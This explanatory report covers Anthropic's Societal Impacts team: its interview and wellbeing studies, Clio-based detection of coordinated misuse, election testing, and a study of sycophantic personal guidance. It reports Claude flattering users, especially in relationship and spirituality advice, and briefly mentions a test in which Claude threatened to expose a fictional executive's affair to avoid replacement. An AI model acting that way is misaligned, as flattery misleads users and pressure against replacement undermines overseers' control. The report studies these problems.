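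They argue that a human interviewer's background affects what people will say. Someone who grew up poor, for example, may find it easier to discuss debt with an interviewer who did too. They also argue that good researchers examine how their own assumptions influence the work, and tell readers about them. Claude has no life of its own to draw on, and in their view it cannot examine its own assumptions in this way. They add that it still carries the assumptions of its training data and its makers, and that Anthropic did not publish the instructions behind Claude's follow-up questions for this study.

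The last complaint is the easiest to act on, because Anthropic could publish those instructions and let outsiders check them for leading questions. The critics' claim that Claude merely executes a series of tasks is less convincing, since Claude adapts its questions to the answers. A shared background between interviewer and respondent doesn't always help, either. Many respondents said they valued AI because it did not judge them, and some people may tell a machine what they would hide from someone like themselves.

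Researchers can also learn from doing the interviews themselves. In an essay, the blogger benn compared Anthropic's study, which took 25 people three months, with the World Bank's, which took almost 400 people two years. The World Bank's researchers in Uzbekistan wrote that the work had let them see their own country "with new eyes". Anthropic's staff said that reading the interviews had moved them too, but nobody could read all 80,508 transcripts closely, and the staff had not been there to ask follow-up questions.

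A team of 25 could not have held so many conversations any other way, so the practical alternatives were a much smaller set of interviews or a large questionnaire. A questionnaire would have given people less room to raise things the team had not thought of. The study is good evidence that certain experiences exist and of how people explain them. It is weaker evidence of how common those experiences are among Claude's users, and it cannot show how common they are in the general population.

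### What participants agreed to

With the consent of the 1,250 professionals, Anthropic published all their transcripts so that other researchers could use them. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined 24 of the interviews with scientists and linked six to specific published works, in some cases identifying the person. Li informed Anthropic. *AgentDoxx* (2026) reports a later check of all 1,250 interviews that produced 43 apparent matches, or 3.4%. The researchers could not confirm how many were correct because nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the participants' identities. People who describe their work in detail can be recognisable without their names, and participants may not have realised this when they consented.

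Before users took part in the larger study, Anthropic told them it would use their answers for research and might publish them without identifying details. Its data terms for those interviews also let it keep the answers for up to five years and use them to improve its models. Researchers see the answers without the user's account details, but staff who enforce the usage policy may review an interview that the company's systems flag.

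Under the same terms, Claude could draw on a participant's earlier conversations during the interview if the participant had turned on Claude's memory feature. Claude may therefore have known a good deal about some people and nothing about others, which is another way the interviews could have differed.

Anthropic changed the terms for interviews completed after 23 March 2026. Under the new terms, it may share responses with selected outside researchers or journalists, subject to choices participants make during the session. It may also analyse one person's answers across several studies and combine them with summaries of how that person uses Claude. Its supplementary privacy policy lists model training among the possible uses.

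Linking answers to usage could help explain why people in the first test described more collaboration than the usage data suggested. The team had compared two different groups, but under the new terms Anthropic can compare what people say with what the same people do. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) contains the first results from a new survey that does this. People's experiences and expectations of AI varied with how they used Claude. But participants now have to trust Anthropic with more information about themselves than a single interview would give.

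## Can the team tell whether using Claude is good for people?

The team cannot tell yet, though its December 2026 wellbeing study brought it closer to an answer. The study linked what people said about their lives to records of how they used Claude, but it cannot show whether Claude made those lives better or worse.

In Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), an article about the team's companionship study, the physician and researcher Eric Topol called for large, rigorous and longer trials. He said that briefly relieving someone's anxiety was not enough. Anthropic wanted to study AI earlier than researchers had studied smartphones, video games and social media. Research on those technologies suggested looking at whether people's use feels deliberate or compulsive, which can matter more than how long it lasts.

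### What the team measured

The team surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. They were active users with paid accounts, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the report's appendices. The questionnaire covered four aspects of wellbeing and drew on self-determination theory, which psychologists have used since the 1980s. The theory holds that people do well when they feel capable, close to others and in charge of their own choices.

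The table gives the main results from 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary of the 47-page report. A correlation of 0 means two scores are unrelated, and 1 means they rise together in a perfectly straight line.

| Measure | What people rated | Positive in March | Correlation with deliberate use | Change by September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | How well their life is going | 70% | 0.17 | Not significant |
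| Capability | Confidence in their skills | 92% | 0.21 | Down from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5 |
| Self-knowledge | How well they know their own views and how they decide | 85% | 0.36 | Not significant |
| Relationships | How connected they feel to other people | 60% | 0.29 | Not significant |

The figure for life satisfaction is close to those for the American and worldwide public in the World Values Survey, an international poll.

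The team also scored how deliberately people used AI, which it called intentionality. In March, 86% said using AI was a considered choice and 76% felt in control of how much they used it, but 38% sometimes used it out of habit. The team compared the answers with 28 days of usage logs, so it did not have to rely on people's memories. But the logs cover only Claude, so someone who uses ChatGPT all day and opens Claude twice a week would look like a light user.

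### Amount, purpose and deliberateness

On Claude.ai, people's minutes of use, active days, number of conversations and time since they started using it had almost no relation to any of the four measures. The heaviest 5% and 1% of users did not score significantly lower, but the top 1% was only 22 people. Heavier users of Claude Code were slightly more satisfied with their lives. The team noted that income could explain this, since well-paid people can more easily afford heavy use and may also be more satisfied.

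The near-zero result is fairly precise. In a sample of 2,192, the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.04, so the team would probably have noticed a link half as strong as the weakest one in the table. But if heavier use goes with better wellbeing for some people and worse wellbeing for others, these opposite links can cancel out. Anthropic acknowledged that its averages might hide such differences.

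How people used Claude was more informative. Those who felt more capable used it more for work and more often handed it whole tasks instead of working through them together. They were also less hostile to Claude and received fewer sycophantic replies. Men who sought emotional support from Claude in a larger share of their conversations felt less capable. The team found no clear link among women, but the difference between the sexes was not statistically significant, so the study does not show that emotional support affects them differently.

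Deliberate use had the most consistent links with wellbeing, though they were modest. Its correlation with self-knowledge was 0.36, which means it accounts for about 13% of the variation in self-knowledge (0.36² = 0.13). It accounts for about 3% of the variation in life satisfaction.

Part of the link with self-knowledge may come from the questions themselves. The team asked people whether they rely on their own judgment and know why they hold their views. It also asked whether they had thought about their decision to use AI. People who like to see themselves as thoughtful will probably agree with all of them. Some people also give high ratings to everything. When the team allowed for that, the links with self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly clear, but those with capability and life satisfaction weakened.

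The team wrote its own questions, and the answers were only moderately consistent. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well answers to related questions agree, was between 0.60 and 0.69, while researchers usually hope for at least 0.70. Inconsistent answers add random noise, which makes correlations look weaker. If both scales had a reliability of 0.65, a true correlation of 0.55 would appear as 0.36 (0.55 × √(0.65 × 0.65)). The true correlations could therefore be stronger than those in the table, or weaker if similar questions inflated the measured ones. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, said that it would have been "fairly easy" to use validated measures, as Faisal reports in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026).

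People who felt that AI extended their abilities scored somewhat higher on all four measures of wellbeing. Others had accepted AI reluctantly, including one who missed writing code by hand but saw no way to go back. According to 凤凰网, people with the highest resignation score rated their life satisfaction nearly one point lower out of five, and their relationships 1.05 points lower. These differences are large, but they presumably compare people at opposite ends of the resignation scale.

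### Younger users and the fall in confidence

Older people used AI more deliberately. The average score rose from 3.54 out of 5 among 18- to 24-year-olds to 4.50 among people aged 65 and over. The team suggested that older people have settled ways of working and can fit AI into them.

Younger people also lost more confidence in their abilities between the two surveys. The average capability score fell by 0.09 points, equivalent to one person in eleven lowering their score by a full point. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, it fell by 0.27. Scores dropped most on the question of whether people were building new skills and knowledge. Anthropic thought people might feel they were improving more slowly than before, rather than getting worse.

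In interviews with 535 participants about their skills, 80% said they had improved a skill or gained a new one, and 15% said a skill had deteriorated. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, 25% reported a deterioration, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over. Of the descriptions of new skills, 69% involved relying on AI, compared with 39% for improved skills.

People who reported losing a skill did not rate their overall capability significantly lower. The team suggested that these people may count what they can do with AI as their own ability. If so, capability scores could stay high while people's unaided skills declined, and only a test without AI would reveal the decline. Questionnaires may miss other harms too, because Anthropic found in its research on disempowerment that users tend to view potentially disempowering conversations favourably.

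It is unclear whether Claude caused the fall in confidence. Changes in how much people used Claude were mostly unrelated to changes in their scores. Many young people also start school or a new job in September, and it is normal to feel less capable in the first weeks. The team had no comparison group of people who do not use Claude, so it could not separate Claude's effect from the time of year. Claude also changed. Between spring and September, the share of conversations containing clearly sycophantic replies fell from 8% to 1% for women and from 2.6% to 0.5% for men.

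An apparent change could also be due to chance. If a researcher tests four independent measures at the usual 5% significance threshold and nothing has really changed, at least one will appear to have changed about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴).

Only 28% of the March participants answered in September. The team compared the same 624 people at both points, so the fall in capability does not simply reflect who dropped out. But nobody knows how the other 1,568 were doing. If their capability had fallen by 0.20 points, the average fall for everyone would have been 0.17, nearly double the published figure, and if it had not changed, the average would have been 0.03. People who had given up on Claude, perhaps because it was doing them no good, were probably among the least likely to answer. The March sample was already limited to people who found Claude worth paying for and agreed to take part.

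### Does deliberate use make people happier?

Suppose that Anna Keller, the invented nurse from Harrow Green, did open her bakery. She uses Claude once a week, for the accounts, and has plenty of friends. Her neighbour Tom is 22, opens Claude every evening without thinking about it, and feels lonely. Their answers fit the team's finding that deliberate users have better relationships, but there are several possible reasons:

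- Tom's habit makes him lonely, because he asks Claude things he used to ask his friends.
- Tom's loneliness leads to the habit, because he has no friends nearby to ask.
- Tom has just moved to the village for his first job, which has left him with few friends and no settled routine for using AI.

Tom would give the same answers in every case, but using Claude more deliberately would cure his loneliness only in the first.

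The team itself suggested that people who feel disconnected may turn to AI by reflex when they could have asked a friend, in which case poor relationships would lead to habitual use rather than the reverse. Age could also explain some of the correlation. 凤凰网 reports that deliberate use and all four wellbeing scores rose almost steadily with age, so deliberate use and wellbeing would be correlated to some extent even if deliberate use had no effect on wellbeing.

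Anthropic acknowledges that the study is observational, cannot show causation, and did not objectively test anyone's skills. Some press coverage was less careful. Europa Press, for example, claimed in the headline of *La forma en que las personas usan la IA* (2026) that the way people use AI influences their wellbeing. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University whom Faisal also cites, noted Anthropic's conflict of interest but said that the findings matched his own observations.

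### What happened when people gave up AI

An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning people to groups at random, so the groups should be alike in age, loneliness and everything else. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 625 people in the US who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. One group had to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other for one day. A browser extension blocked the main AI services and checked whether people had sent ChatGPT any messages.

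By the end, the 14-day group was less lonely than the other group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03, where β is the estimated effect). Its members had also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the group could use AI again, and by then its members also felt more competent and more in charge of their lives. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on mood or broader wellbeing at either point.

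About 85% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity, so AI companionship is unlikely to explain the result. In 7.7% of their written answers about social life, people in the 14-day group described turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Anthropic's interviews with 578 people about relationships fit this explanation, since 7% said they had begun turning to AI instead of asking other people for help. However, 48% said AI had not changed their relationships.

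The experiment also makes Anthropic's result on the amount of use less reassuring. Giving up AI reduced loneliness by about the same amount whether people had used it a little or a lot each day. If that is right, AI could make people lonelier even if loneliness doesn't correlate with minutes of use. The benefit was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts.

This evidence has limits too. Participants knew which group they were in, and all were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who depend on it most. About one in five of the people who finished in the 14-day group broke the rules. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26% versus 14%), although adjusting for this gave similar results. The researchers designed the experiment to detect effects of at least 0.3, so it could have missed smaller effects on mood.

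Faisal mentions another outside study, led by Harvard researchers, in which daily AI users were 30% more likely to experience moderate depression. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's results, but Anthropic measured life satisfaction and compared Claude users with one another. The Harvard study also doesn't show whether AI use contributes to depression or depressed people turn to AI more often.

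### An experiment that could settle the question

Anthropic would need one experiment to find out whether people would be better off without Claude and another to find out whether they would be better off using it more deliberately. For the first, it could repeat Zhao and colleagues' experiment with Claude users, for several months instead of two weeks. Few people may agree to go without AI for that long, and those who do may be the ones who need it least.

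The second is easier, because Anthropic controls the product. It could offer a randomly chosen half of the participants a feature that encourages deliberate use, such as a limit they set themselves. It would then have to compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not, because people who choose to use such a feature may already be different. The effect of deliberate use would be:

effect = difference in wellbeing ÷ difference in deliberate-use score

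If the offer raised the deliberate-use score by 0.5 points and wellbeing by 0.05, each extra point of deliberate use would raise wellbeing by 0.1. This assumes that the feature affects wellbeing only by making use more deliberate, which would be false if a limit annoyed people.

The experiment would need about 1,570 people in each group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). If only 28% stayed until then, as in the wellbeing study, Anthropic would have to start with about 11,000 people in total. That is realistic for a company that interviewed 80,508 users in a week. Anthropic has also run a randomised trial before, to test whether AI help stops software developers from building their skills. A similar test of people's unaided abilities would show whether the fall in confidence among young users reflects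 a real loss of skill.

Anthropic is also offering $5 million in grants for independent evaluations of how AI affects wellbeing, but these evaluations will test how models respond to users, such as someone in distress, and will not follow the users' lives. The team's next step, according to 凤凰网, is to study young people in general, not only Claude's users. That could provide the missing comparison group, but young people who avoid AI probably differ from those who use it in ways that also affect their wellbeing.

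## How does the team's work reach the policy, safeguards and product teams?

When the Societal Impacts team finds a problem with Claude, other people usually have to act on it. Safeguards has used the team's work most regularly. Few documents show the work influencing government policy. The clearest case of a finding from real conversations affecting Claude's training dates from April 2026.

### The spam network

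In late September 2024, Tamkin and colleagues used Clio, the tool that groups conversations by subject, to identify a network of spammers. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Any publisher might ask for keywords, and no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. A few members of the trust and safety team (now Safeguards), who had permission to read suspicious conversations, investigated, concluded that the accounts were automated and working together, and removed them.

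Anthropic's existing defences had missed the network. They relied heavily on classifiers, models that check conversations for violations, and a classifier that judges each conversation separately cannot detect a network if each conversation is harmless. Searching for identical text would not have been enough either. Tamkin and colleagues note that several of the abusive networks they found used formats that could evade such a search, but Clio still grouped the conversations because they had similar meanings.

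One of the other networks used the same elaborate prompt on many accounts to draw Claude into sexually explicit roleplay. Anthropic prohibits such roleplay but does not generally ban someone for a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were acting together. Clio also led staff to accounts that resold access to Claude.

McCain and Tamkin worked with Safeguards to look for weaknesses in the classifiers too. Claude rated a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the team compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so the two measures broadly agreed. The team then examined the groups on which the two disagreed:

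- **Possible misses:** The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group about unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes.
- **Possible false alarms:** The classifiers flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information. They also flagged harmless programming questions about security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

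The team treated Claude's ratings as the correct answers, so some of the apparent misses may be conversations that Claude rated too harshly. A miss also doesn't mean the user got what they asked for, because Claude may have refused the request. Still, the comparison gave Safeguards a list of specific weaknesses to work on, including some that were causing trouble for innocent users.

### How Clio became routine

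Anthropic responded by stepping up its detection of coordinated misuse, according to Field, and McCain said Clio became an "important part of our safety monitoring stack". The company's later publications support this. In December 2024, it was still introducing Clio across its enforcement systems. In an example from Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024), analysts would look more closely at a group titled "generate misleading content for campaign fundraising emails".

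Four months later, investigators were using Clio on much more serious cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) described a business that ran more than 100 fake social media accounts to promote its clients' political views. The business used Claude to write posts and to decide when each account should like, share or comment on other people's posts. Other cases included a recruitment scam and a novice using Claude to write malware. Investigators used Clio alongside classifiers and another summarising tool to find and ban the accounts, but Anthropic did not specify how much each contributed. By August 2025, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) listed Clio among the Safeguards team's methods for ongoing monitoring.

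The other tool, which only Safeguards uses, fills a gap in Clio by examining one user in depth rather than looking for patterns across many. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of someone who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The person could be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. To tell which, Safeguards has a model summarise each of the user's interactions and then summarise the summaries. The two teams shared people as well as software, since Theodore Sumers, who led this work, and Brian Clarke, who helped to design the human review, had both co-written the Clio paper.

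They also sit close together. McCain's desk is a couple of rows from those of the Safeguards staff, and the researchers can send them concerns through a Slack channel. Another channel, Clio Alerts, automatically posts what each team at Anthropic is doing with the tool. Ganguli told Field that he often stares at the channel.

Clio helps investigators find cases faster, but people still have to examine the evidence and make the final decision. At the time of the 2024 paper, Anthropic did not automatically ban accounts based on how Clio had grouped their conversations, since a harmless conversation can end up in a suspicious group.

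### Testing Claude before the 2024 elections

In late 2024, the Societal Impacts team built the infrastructure for testing how people might use Claude to interfere with elections, and ran periodic analyses. Safeguards used the results to decide what to prioritise in its election work.

Anthropic began testing Claude on election questions in the summer of 2023. *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024), which Anthropic published under both Policy and Societal Impacts, describes how outside experts asked Claude questions such as which forms of voter ID are acceptable in Ohio. An earlier version of Claude sometimes gave wrong or outdated answers. A language model then used the experts' questions as examples to write hundreds more, including over 700 about elections in the European Union. Staff checked 64 of these and found that 89% were relevant.

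The tests led to about ten planned fixes, and Anthropic measured the effects of two:

- It told Claude, in the system prompt, when its knowledge ended. Anthropic reported a 47.2% improvement in how often Claude mentioned this date when it should.
- During fine-tuning, it rewarded Claude for referring people to authoritative sources. It reported a 10.4% improvement in how often Claude did so when appropriate.

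The second result is harder to interpret because Anthropic compared Claude 2 with Claude 3 Opus, which differed in many other ways, some of which may have contributed to the improvement. Anthropic also tightened its rules against election misinformation and campaigning, and showed American users a banner linking to TurboVote, a voting information service.

Clio then showed the company how people were using Claude. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reported that less than 1% of Claude.ai conversations concerned elections. In about two thirds of those during the week of the US vote, people asked Claude to explain or analyse politics. Over the year, Anthropic took about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide, including warnings and some bans. Most of the activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing promotional material, which breaks its rules but is very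 different from the mass disinformation that many people feared. These findings can help Safeguards decide where to spend its time. They do not rule out a small, well-hidden operation, because Clio is poor at finding rare behaviour.

Anthropic was still testing Claude on elections in April 2026, ahead of that year's midterms.

### Influence on government policy

The team tends to choose questions that policymakers care about, such as discrimination, elections and jobs. Durmus told Field that the policy team is one of the three teams her colleagues work with most closely. Ganguli argued that reporting what the data show helps build policymakers' trust. But relevant research does not always reach policymakers, and there are few documented cases of Anthropic using the team's results to argue a point to a government.

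The earliest and clearest case is *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2022), in which Clark urged a Senate committee to expand the role of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US measurement agency, in testing AI. One of his reasons was that developers don't always know what their models can do, which was the central finding of *Predictability and Surprise*, the paper that Ganguli had led earlier that year. Clark cited the paper in a footnote and gave the example of users discovering that GPT-3 could do some basic programming. He also supported a national computing facility for academics, much like the paper's first proposal.

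The next year, in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) described six areas of Anthropic's safety research to senators. Under the last, "Societal Impacts and Evaluations", he mentioned the same paper and the team's red-teaming study, but he didn't base a recommendation on this research. When describing what the company was doing about risk, he focused on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of precautions against catastrophic harm that become stricter as models become more capable.

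By 2025 the team had much more to offer, including its first results from Clio, but Clark did not cite its research in his June testimony to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party or in his written answers that September. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) discussed tests of what AI models could do in cyberattacks and biology, and an experiment in which Claude threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair to avoid being replaced. In *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) credited the Frontier Red Team with analysing the Chinese company DeepSeek's model.

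Clark may still have thought the research important. The hearing was about competition with China, and a study of how people use Claude for career advice would have added little. This suggests that the team's work is most useful to the company's lobbyists on subjects other than national security.

Jobs are one such subject, where Anthropic has made more use of data from the Economic Index, which grew out of the team's research. Semafor's *Anthropic presses lawmakers on AI’s economic impact* (2025) describes a visit to Washington that September by Amodei and Clark, who planned to push for a federal policy on job automation. The company had just published figures showing that the District of Columbia used Claude more than any state did. The figures were timely, but that does not prove that they came up in the meetings.

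The connection is more explicit in Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025), a set of policy ideas. It begins with an Index finding that users were increasingly handing Claude whole tasks instead of working through them with it. The finding helped explain why governments should prepare for disruption, but it could not show which policies would work. In its June 2026 economic proposals, Anthropic cited an Index report in a footnote to show that people use Claude more in the United States than in any other country.

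None of these documents shows a government changing a law or rule because of the team's findings. Such influence is hard to trace because an official may read a study or hear about it in a briefing without citing it. The team has also addressed governments directly in its publications, for example by arguing against requiring human approval for every action by an AI agent.

### Who chooses the projects

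The team's freedom to choose its own projects may make it harder to get the results used. Executives rarely assign the projects, so people elsewhere in the company do not always know what the team is doing. Amodei once suggested that the team study AI's economic effects, not knowing that it was already discussing how to do so.

Ganguli has the most contact with executives. According to Field, he meets Kaplan, the chief science officer, alone once a month, but does not talk to Amodei regularly. He and Kaplan often discuss how the team's research could do more to improve Anthropic's products. Other members occasionally present results to the leadership, with no fixed schedule. Ganguli said that he had never felt unsupported by executives, though their support for the research does not commit them to acting on it.

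Safeguards was waiting for the results of the election work because it had decisions to make. A study that begins with a researcher's curiosity may have nobody waiting for it, so the team has to persuade busy colleagues that the finished work matters. If executives assigned every project, more of the research might be used, but they would probably choose fewer subjects without obvious commercial value.

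In December 2025, most of the team's members told Field that they wanted the company to use their research more, including in the Claude chatbot and Claude Code. The election tests had already led to changes in Claude's fine-tuning, and teams across Anthropic were using Clio to check how well their safeguards and training methods worked. But the members also wanted their findings about people to change how Claude behaved towards those people. Five months later, the team published a study that achieved much of this.

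### What people ask Claude to help them decide

For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), the team randomly sampled 1 million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. Claude then picked out those in which someone wanted to know what they personally should do, such as whether to take a job or how to talk to a person they were attracted to. It excluded general questions and requests for facts. This left 37,657 conversations, or about 6% of the 639,000.

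| Subject | Share of guidance conversations |
|---|---|
| Health and wellness | 27% |
| Work and career | 26% |
| Relationships | 12% |
| Personal finance | 11% |
| Personal development, law, parenting, ethics, spirituality and anything else | 24% |

The team used an automated grader to measure how often Claude was sycophantic. The grader checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. One sign of sycophancy was agreeing that someone's partner was "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side of the story. Another was interpreting ordinary friendliness as romantic interest because the user hoped it was.

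Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. The team decided to work on relationships because that topic had the most sycophantic conversations. There were about 1,100 of them, based on the published percentages, or a third of all the sycophantic conversations in the sample.

The team offered two reasons for the high rate. People challenged Claude's advice more often when the subject was relationships (21% of conversations, compared with an average of 15% for other subjects). Claude was also more likely to be sycophantic when people challenged it (18%, compared with 9% when they did not).

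These figures explain very little of the difference. If Claude gave in at the same rates whatever the subject, more frequent challenges would raise sycophancy by only about half a percentage point:

- relationships: 0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9% = 10.9%
- other subjects: 0.15 × 18% + 0.85 × 9% = 10.4%

The actual rate for relationships was 25%, so most of the gap must have another cause. Claude may give in more easily when users challenge it about their partner than about their pension. The team also mentioned that Claude hears only one side of a quarrel, which could lead it to take the user's side even if the user never argues with it.

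### From the findings to Claude's training

Anthropic used the results to train two new models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The team first identified the ways people put pressure on Claude, such as criticising its first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. Anthropic used these to build invented conversations about relationships. In training, Claude wrote two responses to each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well the responses followed Claude's constitution.

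The team tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the feedback button. It gave the new model part of each conversation as if the model had written the earlier replies itself. This is a demanding test because Claude tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies, so a model that seems to have flattered the user already is likely to continue.

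On relationship questions, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Both new models also improved on personal guidance as a whole, even though the new training conversations were only about relationships. In one example, a person asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the person objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages were not clingy, but pointed out that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

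The team could not tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because Anthropic changes many things between models. To find out, it would have needed to train two otherwise identical models, one with the invented conversations and one without. Claude was also the grader in both training and testing, so the new models may partly have learned what a Claude grader scores highly. Staff checked a small number of the test grades by hand, which offers some protection against this.

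All seven team members whom Field introduced are among the study's 24 authors. They include Tamkin, whose move to Alignment may have made it easier to get the findings into training, although Anthropic did not say who arranged this.

The changes went into the models that power Anthropic's products, so chatbot users should have noticed them. Changes to the products themselves, such as the election banner, are harder to find. Team members had also hoped to influence Claude Code, but a study of relationship advice was unlikely to help much with that.

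The study also gave the team ideas for new evaluations. Some people who asked Claude about medication doses, infant care, immigration or credit card debt said they could not find or afford a professional. Claude usually recommends human help in such cases, which is of little use to people who can't get it. Anthropic plans to write tests for these high-stakes subjects. It also wants to use Anthropic Interviewer to ask people what they did after Claude advised them.

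## What changed when economics became a separate team and the Anthropic Institute was formed?

The Societal Impacts team lost economics, one of its main subjects, and came under a new chief. By early 2026, a separate group of economists had taken over the Anthropic Economic Index, which the team had started. In March, Anthropic put both groups into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, under Jack Clark.

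### The economists take over the Index

The team was already discussing economic research when Amodei sent a message suggesting it, and the first Index report came out in February 2025. For the Index, Claude matches each anonymised conversation to a work task in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in their jobs, and classifies it as augmentation or automation. Use is concentrated, with the ten most common tasks making up 24% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 and fixing software errors alone making up 6%.

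The team was still recruiting for this work in 2025, when its job advert named the economy as one of three main areas. Several later documents help to date the split:

- September 2025: The third Index report is the oldest of ten publications that Anthropic listed under Economic Research in May 2026. The company may have put it there after the fact.
- October 2025: Anthropic was looking for an economist to work on quarterly Index reports and studies of particular industries. The advert's address on one job board contained the words "economist-policy", a faint hint that the job belonged to the policy staff.
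- January 2026: Three researchers whom Field had not introduced as members of Ganguli's team led the fourth report.
- February 2026: A job board carried a similar advert, now under the title Anthropic's *Research Economist, Economic Research*.

Economic Research therefore had its own name by February 2026 and probably became separate in the five months before that.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* from January (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) also gives some idea of who moved. Its equal lead authors are Ruth Appel, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory. McCain and Tamkin are among the other four authors, while Ganguli, Handa and Stern appear only in the acknowledgements. Tamkin was already working in Alignment by then, so helping to write the report did not mean belonging to the economists' team. All seven people Field introduced later co-wrote the April study of personal guidance.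 None of this shows that any of them moved to economics. Anthropic seems to have built the new team around other people, although one or two of those people may have been among the Societal Impacts members Field did not name.

Outside coverage did not always distinguish the two teams. In March 2026 the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, summarising a TIME investigation, still described Ganguli's team as the one studying how Claude affects the labour market.

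### What the new team did with the subject

The economists studied more than which tasks people bring to Claude. In the January report, Appel and colleagues estimated how often Claude succeeded at each task, and used this to work out how much of an occupation it could perform. They also considered what would be left of a job without the tasks people already give to Claude. Travel agents would lose complex planning and keep routine ticket sales, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. This assumes that people stop doing the tasks they use Claude for, which may not happen.

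By November 2026 the team, now called Economics, was also researching questions it could not answer from conversations with Claude. Anthropic listed a model of how AI may affect growth, jobs and wages by 2030, and an index of what robots can do. According to the index, robots can already do three quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of them. A small group that also had to study companionship and elections would have struggled to find time for this research.

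The two teams' work still partly overlaps. The economics team published its own analysis of the 81,000 interviews that Huang had led. It has also reported on how AI is changing employment inside Anthropic, which Societal Impacts had surveyed in 2025.

McCrory now speaks publicly about jobs and does not always agree with Amodei. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that McCrory thought the labour market was still healthy and disruption from AI had not shown up yet, while Amodei had repeatedly warned that it was coming fast and could be severe. McCrory conceded that if AI began to automate innovation itself, standard economic models would allow for the kind of runaway change that Amodei fears.

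### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic announced the Institute on 11 March 2026. It brought together Societal Impacts, Economic Research and the Frontier Red Team, and its purpose was to tell the public what the company was learning about powerful AI while building it. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put the Institute's staff at about 30. Clark expected that number to double every year for the foreseeable future, which would mean about 240 people by March 2029.

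The first hires went mostly to the Institute's other subjects, and Anthropic did not announce a founding hire for Societal Impacts. Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, joined to study how AI could change the nature of economic activity. Zoë Hitzig, who had left OpenAI after it decided to put advertisements in ChatGPT, joined to connect the economic research to the training of Claude. Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, was to lead work on AI and the rule of law. Anthropic was also starting an effort to forecast AI progress.

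Clark became Head of Public Benefit after more than five years in charge of public policy. Sarah Heck, the head of external affairs and a former White House official, took over the Public Policy team. Clark, who is responsible for the research, therefore no longer runs the company's lobbying. This makes the research only modestly more independent of what Anthropic wants from governments, because he is still a co-founder.

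In Field's article *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*, Clark gave several reasons for the change, mainly the pace of AI progress. Clark expected powerful AI, Anthropic's term for something close to artificial general intelligence, by the end of 2026 or early 2027. Clark also felt that in 2025, policy matters such as SB 53, California's law on AI safety, had taken time that should have gone to subjects such as AI research and development.

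Another reason, Clark said, was that Anthropic's researchers had studied conversations with Claude and tested how persuasive or sycophantic it was, but had spent less time asking users about their own experiences. Clark compared AI with social media, whose effect on society went well beyond what happened on the platforms, and wanted to know "How does the use of AI change people?" Societal Impacts had already interviewed 80,508 users by then, so Clark was backing a change that was under way.

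### A dispute with the Pentagon, and who gets the computers

Anthropic formed the Institute days after suing the US government for designating it a supply-chain risk, a designation that would bar the company's clients from using its technology in their work for the Department of Defense. Anthropic alleged that the administration had illegally blacklisted it for setting "red lines" on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. President Trump had also ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Engadget's *Anthropic is opening an office in DC while battling Pentagon in court*. The company told the court that it could lose hundreds of millions of dollars of revenue in 2026, or several billion in the worst case.

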